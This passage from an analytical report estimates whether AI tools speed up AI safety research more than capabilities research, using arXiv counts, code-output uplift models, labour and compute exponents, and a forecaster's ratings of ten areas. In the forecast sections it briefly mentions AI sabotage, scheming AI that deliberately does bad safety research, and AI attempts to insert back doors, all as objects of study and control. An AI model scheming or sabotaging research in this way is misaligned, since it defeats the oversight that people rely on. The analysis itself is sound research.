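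arXiv received a record 42,152 submissions in October despite its author cap, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). But the cap can still change what each submission contains and under whose name it is submitted. Someone who would have posted four thin papers in a month might combine them into two, which would lower the count but not the amount of research. Because the limit applies only to the submitter, the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns submitting.

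Two papers a month is 24 a year, far more than the averages in the example, so the cap directly affects only very prolific people and those who submit for a whole group. If capabilities research has more such submitters, its output will seem to slow down in October 2026 and safety will seem to catch up. The simplest precaution is to end the main analysis in September. To extend it, the evaluator could count at most two papers per submitter per month in earlier years too. That would make the counts consistent, but it wouldn't correct for changes in how people divide up their work.

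Earlier arXiv rules may have affected safety research more than capabilities research. In autumn 2025, 404 Media reported that arXiv would restrict review articles and position papers in computer science, and it now accepts them only after peer review. Researchers in a field with many conceptual arguments and few experiments probably write more position papers, so this restriction alone could have lowered the count of safety papers. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) reports that in May 2026 arXiv also announced one-year bans for authors who leave clear traces of unchecked AI output, such as made-up references. A study that covers these dates should check whether its result holds when reviews and position papers are excluded.

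### From merged code to uplift

Code is a record of work that never becomes a paper, and companies have plenty of it. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors each merged eight times as much code per day into its codebase as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Kwa worked out what this implies for researchers' output as a whole. The simplest version uses the Cobb-Douglas form from earlier:

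U = M<sup>β</sup>

M is the growth in code output and β is the share of their time that researchers spent on code before AI. Kwa takes β to be a half, roughly the median of what people consider reasonable, and assumes that AI speeds up only code. The uplift is then the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The formula differs from g<sup>s</sup>, used earlier for literature, in that M measures how much more code people produce and g how much faster they produce it. The two are equal under Cobb-Douglas but differ in general, and M turns out to be the better starting point. Kwa shows this by varying σ, which measures how easily code can replace other work:

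| σ | Coding speedup needed for eight times the code | Share of time now spent on code | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers move their time away from coding as it gets faster. Producing eight times the code would then take an enormous coding speedup, which would also free a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, researchers spend nearly all their time on it, and a much smaller speedup is enough to produce eight times the code. The uplift is about the same in both cases. Fixed proportions (σ = 0) can't explain the eightfold increase, because code output could at most double when half the work is unaffected by AI.

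This stability is partly luck. For σ near 1, the change in the logarithm of U is approximately

β(1 − β) × [(ln M)<sup>2</sup>/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1)

and the expression in square brackets is zero when M is e<sup>2</sup>, or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8. For a team whose code output had only tripled, the same model gives an uplift of 1.88 at σ = 0.5 and 1.59 at σ = 2.

The choice of β matters much more. Eight times the code means an uplift of 1.87 if β is 0.3 and 4.29 if β is 0.7. Kwa sets β to 0.5 for simplicity and says a fuller analysis should vary it.

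Kwa also considers the case where AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. If the gain on high-stakes code is only a third as large on a log scale, the uplift falls to between 2.33 and 2.66, depending on how much of the original coding was low-stakes. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

Wordy code is one reason the figure could be too high. In METR's first trial with software developers, they wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Adjusting for a middle value of 1.83 reduces Anthropic's eightfold increase to 4.4, and the uplift to between 1.84 and 2.08. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that. Code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of it, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times over the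 next two quarters.

Some of the new code may be barely useful, like the other Cadillac tasks described earlier. People at METR have used AI to diagram all the dependencies between a project's tasks, and to redo a project's entire statistical method just for one check. The model allows for extra code being worth less, but it assumes that people divide their time to produce the most research. Some may write code with AI because it is fun.

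Anthropic judged in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling the pace of the company's progress. This doesn't necessarily conflict with an uplift of 2.5, since progress also depends on computing power. Kwa cites an estimate that researchers would have to be about 3.5 times as productive to double the pace.

Anthropic's figure covers the whole company, so it doesn't show whether safety or capabilities staff gained more. Comparing them would first require Anthropic to publish M for each team, and β from before the team began to use AI. The same growth in code could mean very different uplifts. If both teams merged eight times as much code, but safety staff used to spend 30% of their time on code and pre-training staff 50%, the uplifts would be 1.87 and 2.83, and the differential uplift would be 0.66. The safety team would need to merge 32 times as much code as before to match the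 pre-training team's uplift.

The company would also have to check that lines of code are comparable between the two teams. Engineers who don't know which team wrote the code could review a random sample from before and after AI and judge how many lines each piece needed for what it does. Repository records would show how much of the new code was still in use three months later. If wordiness halves the true M for only one team, that team's uplift falls by 29% at β = 0.5, enough to reverse many plausible results. Moves between teams can also distort the comparison. Anthropic counts anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months as an active contributor, so taking in several part-time coders would lower a safety team's average.

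Even complete data of this kind would measure the effect of coding agents, not literature tools. For literature tools, M would have to be the growth in each researcher's literature work, such as the number of papers they find and read, and β would be the share s from the earlier formulas. If safety researchers had previously spent a quarter of their time on literature work and now got through twice as much of it, their uplift would range from 1.13 at σ = 2 to 1.26 at σ = 0.5. A company could estimate M for each team from its library and browser logs, provided it counted papers people opened and spent time on and excluded those that only an agent had read.

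## Allowing for the differences between the two fields

Safety and capabilities research could advance at different rates even if a literature tool helped researchers in both fields equally. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which the tool doesn't provide. If everyone became 20% more productive, the field that depends less on big experiments would speed up more.

### Labour and computing power

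Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests a rough formula for the speed of AI research and development:

progress = labour<sup>0.55</sup> × compute<sup>0.45</sup>

Labour is how fast the researchers work, and compute is the computing power they have for experiments. The exponents add up to 1, so doubling both inputs doubles the speed of progress. A literature tool changes only labour, so an uplift of U multiplies that speed by U<sup>0.55</sup>. Greenblatt isn't sure of the exponents and finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible.

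The formula describes AI research as a whole, which is mostly capabilities research. Safety research may well have a higher labour exponent, since some of it needs little computing power and theoretical work needs almost none. The table shows how much the exponent matters:

| Labour exponent | Progress if uplift is 1.2 | Progress if uplift is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.06 | 1.23 |
| 0.55 | 1.11 | 1.46 |
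| 0.7 | 1.14 | 1.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | 1.74 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

Suppose the exponent is 0.8 for safety (an invented value) and 0.55 for capabilities. If both groups have an uplift of 1.2, safety progress speeds up by 16% and capabilities progress by 11%. Safety researchers would need an uplift of only 1.13 for their field to match that 11%. In the earlier two-group example, safety's advantage of 1.4% in output per researcher would become 2.2% in field progress.

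Some forecasters think labour matters even less to capabilities. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models progress in algorithms with compute as the only input:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>1−β</sup> × E<sup>λ</sup>

Here A is the state of the algorithms, E is the compute spent on research, and β allows for ideas getting harder to find as the field advances. The paper makes this assumption partly because it is plausible and partly because it keeps the model simple. If it were true, a tool that only made researchers faster would not speed up capabilities.

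The same equation also gives the long-run effect of a one-off uplift. If E, the combination of labour and compute in Greenblatt's formula, grows at a steady rate, the uplift eventually puts the field ahead by a fixed amount of time, and the field then advances at its old rate. Kwa notes that compute is tripling every year, which by itself multiplies research input by about 1.6 a year. An uplift of 1.2 multiplies research input by 1.11, so it brings capabilities forward by about two and a half months. If safety has an exponent of 0.8 and its input grows by 30% a year (also invented), the same uplift brings safety forward by nearly seven months. A slow-growing field gains more time because it would have taken longer to reach the same point without the tool.

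Better algorithms are also only part of AI progress. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of it to algorithms and the rest to bigger training runs. An uplift of 1.2 would then speed up AI progress by about 7%, and doubling its pace would require an uplift of about 5.3. The uplift of about 3.5 mentioned earlier would double only the pace of algorithmic progress.

In April 2026, Anthropic judged that AI had fallen well short of doubling the company's pace of progress, which is consistent with a large gap between productivity and progress. Kwa reports that Anthropic also said AI was speeding up engineering more than research judgment. Anthropic explained that researchers still have to test promising ideas at scale, which takes compute. Under Greenblatt's formula, even Kwa's central uplift of 2.5 would make research only about 1.7 times as fast. In its September system card for Claude Mythos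 5.1, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling of its pace due to AI.

The size of the gap is disputed. Anthropic estimated in April that doubling its progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times the fourfold uplift its staff had reported. That implies a labour exponent of about 0.19, in which case an uplift of 1.2 would add less than 4% to capabilities progress. Greenblatt thinks 40 is far too high if it means that people work 40 times as fast, though it may make sense if the survey measured something looser.

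Measuring a field's progress directly doesn't show how much a tool contributed to it. Anthropic combines hundreds of benchmarks into one index of its models' abilities. In the period leading up to Claude Mythos Preview, this index rose 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison starts. The company interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains came from human research without much help from AI. Such an index would be harder to build for safety, where researchers often disagree about what counts as progress.

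### A forecast for ten research areas

One forecaster has tried to predict the order in which AI will make ten areas of safety and capabilities research ten times as fast as they are with today's tools. The forecaster rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher ratings for areas that AI could speed up more easily, and then took a weighted average.

Safety scored 5.21 on average and capabilities 6.45. Averaging the published ratings within each field shows where the difference comes from:

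| Factor | Weight | Safety | Capabilities | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on success | 2.5 | 3.4 | 7.5 | +1.18 |
| Limited by labour rather than compute | 2.5 | 8.1 | 4.5 | −1.05 |
| Routine engineering rather than insight | 1.5 | 4.9 | 7.1 | +0.38 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.5 | 5.6 | +0.01 |
| Companies' incentive to automate | 0.5 | 4.0 | 9.1 | +0.30 |
| Low risk of sabotage by the AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 | +0.34 |
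| Available papers and code | 0.2 | 3.3 | 6.8 | +0.08 |
| Weighted average | | 5.21 | 6.45 | +1.24 |

Capabilities researchers can often tell whether an idea worked from a number, such as training cost or a benchmark score. Safety researchers have fewer tests like that, which gives capabilities research its largest advantage. Safety research depends less on compute, which almost cancels that advantage, so the remaining gap comes mainly from the need for insight, the risk of sabotage and companies' incentives.

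Scores vary a lot within each field. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model act over many steps, scores highest at 7.35, followed by the efficiency of training and running models at 7.09. Alignment theory scores lowest at 4.04. But better algorithms for pre-training score only 5.37, because testing them takes so much compute. That is lower than three safety areas: interpretability (5.53), tests for dangerous capabilities (5.93), and AI control (5.78), which covers methods for preventing harm even from a model working against its developers.

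Capabilities stays ahead under most reasonable weights. It would still lead by 0.08 if feedback had no weight, and the weight on compute would have to rise from 2.5 to about 5.4 to eliminate the gap. The ratings are a bigger worry than the weights. The forecaster spent about a week on the project, skimmed papers and AI-written "deep research" reports, and averaged their own ratings with those from Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. The AI models account for three-eighths of each rating, and Claude also helped with the forecaster's own ratings for insight. If the human and AI ratings both reflect a belief that safety research is vague and hard to check, averaging them won't remove its effect.

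The scores also don't translate into speedups, so a gap of 1.24 points doesn't mean that capabilities gains any particular percentage more. Because one factor is about compute, the forecast already concerns field progress rather than researchers' uplift, and applying Greenblatt's exponents to it would count compute twice. If we leave that factor out to get closer to uplift, the gap in favour of capabilities grows to 3.23 points.

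The forecast covers automation in general, and literature tools are a special case. Sabotage is a smaller concern when the tool only finds and summarises papers, and companies' incentives matter less when a tool is open to everyone. Dropping both factors reduces the original gap to 0.66. But the supply of papers should probably have a weight much higher than 0.2, and raising it to 2.5 would bring the gap back up to 1.33. The forecaster also notes that the model leaves out partial automation, which is the only kind a literature tool offers.

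### Objections to the forecast

A commenter argued that the forecast gives too little weight to task length. Future AI systems may do well on tasks that take hours but fail on tasks that take months. Many safety projects could still make progress with short tasks, while capabilities researchers would need longer and longer ones. To test whether a change improves a model that can already do a week's work, they might have to let it work for a week. The forecaster deferred to the commenter's experience but asked why capabilities tasks should be longer.

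The commenter conceded that there were exceptions. Efficiency researchers can hold a model's abilities constant and measure the cost, and pre-training researchers can measure how well a model predicts text. The commenter also decided that the point was about feedback rather than task length, which makes it more important because feedback has two and a half times the weight. If capabilities research lost half its advantage on feedback, the overall gap would fall from 1.24 to 0.65. If it lost the whole advantage, it would still be slightly ahead of safety research.

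The same commenter objected to the treatment of scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its users. Such a system might do bad safety research on purpose, but the commenter thought it quite possible that AI systems won't scheme, in which case safety research might keep up with capabilities. The forecaster agreed that a better model would treat these as two separate cases, but had already halved the weight on scheming and said that removing it wouldn't change the conclusion. The published ratings support this, since the gap without scheming is still 0.94.

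Another objection was that some areas benefit from large amounts of mediocre work. A control team can use a hundred mediocre examples of an AI trying to insert a back door into a program, even if they would fool only an amateur, whereas a pre-training team has little use for a hundred mediocre ideas. The forecaster accepted this as a possible eighth factor, but pointed out that it overlaps with feedback, because making many bad attempts is practical only if people can easily pick out the good ones. The factor would favour control and tests for dangerous capabilities, but also the production of training data, which the forecast counts as capabilities research.

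Quantity may matter less for literature tools than for automated experiments. A researcher who gets 300 papers instead of 30 still has to decide which to read. An exhaustive search helps most when missing one paper would be a serious problem, for example when someone claims that no known method detects a certain kind of deception.

### Arguments that safety gains more

Some safety researchers expect AI to help most with theory. AI has been getting better at mathematics faster than at automating AI research, so for a while people may be able to prove things about models faster than they can build stronger ones. Proofs are also more valuable in safety, because a safety method may have to work every time, while capabilities researchers can try many things and keep whatever works. Theory needs little compute, so its labour exponent is close to 1. An uplift of 1.10 would therefore speed up theoretical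 safety work by 10%, while capabilities researchers would need an uplift of 1.19 for the same speedup.

Critics doubt that proofs are the bottleneck. Before a machine can prove that a system is safe, someone has to define "safe" mathematically, and nobody has a systematic way to do that. One critic pointed out that theory has contributed little to deep learning over the past two decades. Another pointed out that a better theory of training could lead to better training methods, which would help capabilities. The forecast is pessimistic about theory for similar reasons. Alignment theory scores 10 for its low need for compute but only 1.5 for routine work and 1.38 for feedback.

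A literature tool could help with the step before the proof by finding how other fields have made a vague idea precise. The graded test of safety and capabilities questions described earlier could include some about this step, to check whether the tool does it well.

Another proposal is to build the tools around safety researchers' needs by training models on their feedback and continually checking that the models get better at helping with safety research in particular. A sceptic replied that people planning data centres would also like an AI that can help with complex problems, so the proposal amounted to building a generally useful system and letting safety researchers use it first. The proposer answered that the feedback would be specific to safety work, so most of the benefit would be too, though tools for collecting feedback could be useful in any field.

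People also disagree about whether such training can improve a model in one field without improving it much in others. Some point out that asking models to think step by step improved their answers on all kinds of problems and encouraged developers to train models to reason at length. Others say that this was unusual and that training on a narrow subject usually doesn't help much with other subjects. In their view, good philosophical discussions might make a model better at philosophy without making it much better at designing neural networks.

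Whether a research-synthesis tool speeds safety research more than capabilities research probably depends on what the developer adds. An index of forum posts about alignment is of little use to someone trying to make training cheaper. A better way of ranking search results would help both fields, and a competitor could copy it.

One interpretability researcher's experience shows how much the gain can vary within safety research. The researcher had thought that speeding up safety research tenfold would take AI systems powerful enough to be dangerous. After noticing how much time repetitive experiments took, they estimated that another 6 to 12 months of tool improvements, even without better underlying models, could make their project 3 to 5 times as fast as it had been a year earlier.

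Two months later the researcher lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2 times. The project was the same, but the team had switched from toy models to real ones. With the toy models, they had tried many small variations in runs that took less than an hour and had fairly concrete measures of success. Now the runs took more than three hours, the results were harder to interpret, and the team had to think harder about which variations to try. The researcher still expected safety research to speed up more than they had originally thought, but less than they had estimated two months before.

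These estimates are about tools for running experiments, but project stage could distort any comparison of the fields. A survey that happened to reach safety teams while they were working on toy models would show a much larger gain than the same survey a few months later. An evaluator should therefore record each project's stage and how long its experiments take.

### Spillovers and people who change fields

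Some safety results help capabilities research, as learning from human feedback did, and some capabilities results help safety research. For instance, a better model is usually better at helping with safety experiments. Capabilities research is so much larger that even a small share of its results can matter a lot to safety.

Suppose that safety research produces 100 useful results a year and capabilities research 2,000. A tenth of the safety results also help capabilities, and 1% of the capabilities results also help safety (all invented figures). Safety then benefits from 120 results and capabilities from 2,010. Now a tool raises the number of safety results by 10% and capabilities results by 5%:

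| | Results that help safety | Results that help capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 100 + 20 = 120 | 2,000 + 10 = 2,010 |
| With the tool | 110 + 21 = 131 | 2,100 + 11 = 2,111 |
| Increase | 9.2% | 5.0% |

Safety research would speed up 4.8% more than capabilities research without spillovers. Spillovers reduce the difference to 3.9%, because safety gets a sixth of its useful results from capabilities research, and those results grow at the slower capabilities rate.

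This example treats all results as equally important, but one exceptional result can outweigh hundreds of others. It also ignores what would have happened anyway. Companies already work hard on general abilities, so if a safety team discovers a better training method, a company might have found it a few months later. In that case, the spillover speeds up capabilities research by only those few months. An evaluator could ask experts to trace a sample of important results back to their origins and estimate how much later each would otherwise have been found.

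A tool can also affect which field people work in. Someone moving from capabilities to safety has to learn a scattered literature, and a good literature tool makes that easier. In the earlier example, with 1,000 safety researchers and 20,000 capabilities researchers, 50 people moving to safety would increase the safety workforce by 5% and reduce the capabilities workforce by 0.25%. That 5% is nearly as large as the 5.7% that safety gained directly from the tool, although newcomers would probably be less productive at first. If they produced 60% as much as an established safety researcher, safety would gain 3%.

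People may also move the other way, since the same tool makes it easier for a safety researcher to prepare for a capabilities job. To keep this separate from uplift, the evaluator should classify people by the field they worked in before they got the tool and report later moves separately. Pay and funding also influence these decisions, so the moves count as an effect of the tool only if people with access move more often than similar people without it. A trial that staggers access could test this.

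### Combining the estimates

After estimating differential uplift and correcting it for known biases, an evaluator still has to state how uncertain the result is. This is easier on a log scale, where errors that multiply a ratio become additive. A log differential of 0 means equal uplift, and a positive value means safety researchers gain more.

Suppose the central estimate is 0.08, which corresponds to a differential uplift of 1.083. Three sources of error remain (the figures are again invented):

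- 0.06 for reporting bias, because the two groups may exaggerate by different amounts
- 0.05 for adoption, because the survey may have missed more non-users in one group
- 0.04 for classification, because some people may be in the wrong group

These are standard errors. If they are independent, the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(0.06<sup>2</sup> + 0.05<sup>2</sup> + 0.04<sup>2</sup>) = 0.088

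The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.09 to 0.25. Expressed as a ratio, this is a differential uplift of 0.91 to 1.29. If the errors follow a bell curve and the evaluator had no prior expectation about the result, there is about an 82% chance that safety researchers gain more. An evaluator who had expected a small difference, say with about a two-thirds chance of being within 0.1 of zero, should lower this to about 75%.

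Comparing progress in the two fields, rather than their researchers' uplift, requires multiplying each group's log uplift by its field's labour exponent. Suppose the log uplifts are 0.18 for safety and 0.10 for capabilities, with all the uncertainty in the safety figure and about an 82% chance that safety's uplift is larger. If both fields have an exponent of 0.55, the difference in progress is 0.044. The difference and its standard error shrink by the same proportion, so the chance that safety gains more stays at about 82%. If safety's exponent is 0.8 and capabilities' is still 0.55, the difference is 0.089 and the chance is about 90%. If safety's exponent is only 0.3, because most safety work requires expensive experiments on large models, the chance is about even.

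Errors are often not independent, and what this does to the result depends on what they share. Exaggeration by the same factor in both groups still cancels out of the ratio. But if the three errors tend to favour the same field, they add up instead of partly cancelling:

| Correlation between the errors | Standard error | 95% interval | Chance that safety gains more |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 0.063 | −0.04 to 0.20 | 90% |
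| 0 | 0.088 | −0.09 to 0.25 | 82% |
| 0.5 | 0.123 | −0.16 to 0.32 | 74% |
| 1 | 0.150 | −0.21 to 0.37 | 70% |

A positive correlation is likely when several inputs come from one survey. If that survey mostly reaches safety researchers who are enthusiastic about AI, it will overstate both how many safety researchers use the tool and how much the tool helps them. The evaluator can reduce the problem by using different sources, such as account records for adoption and timed tasks for the speedup.

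Repeating a survey reduces the error from chance, but not the error from a question that safety and capabilities researchers interpret differently. Suppose the reporting error of 0.06 consists of 0.033 from chance and 0.05 from such a question. Averaging five surveys that use the same question would reduce the total only to 0.052. If the error were due entirely to chance, averaging five surveys would reduce it to 0.027.
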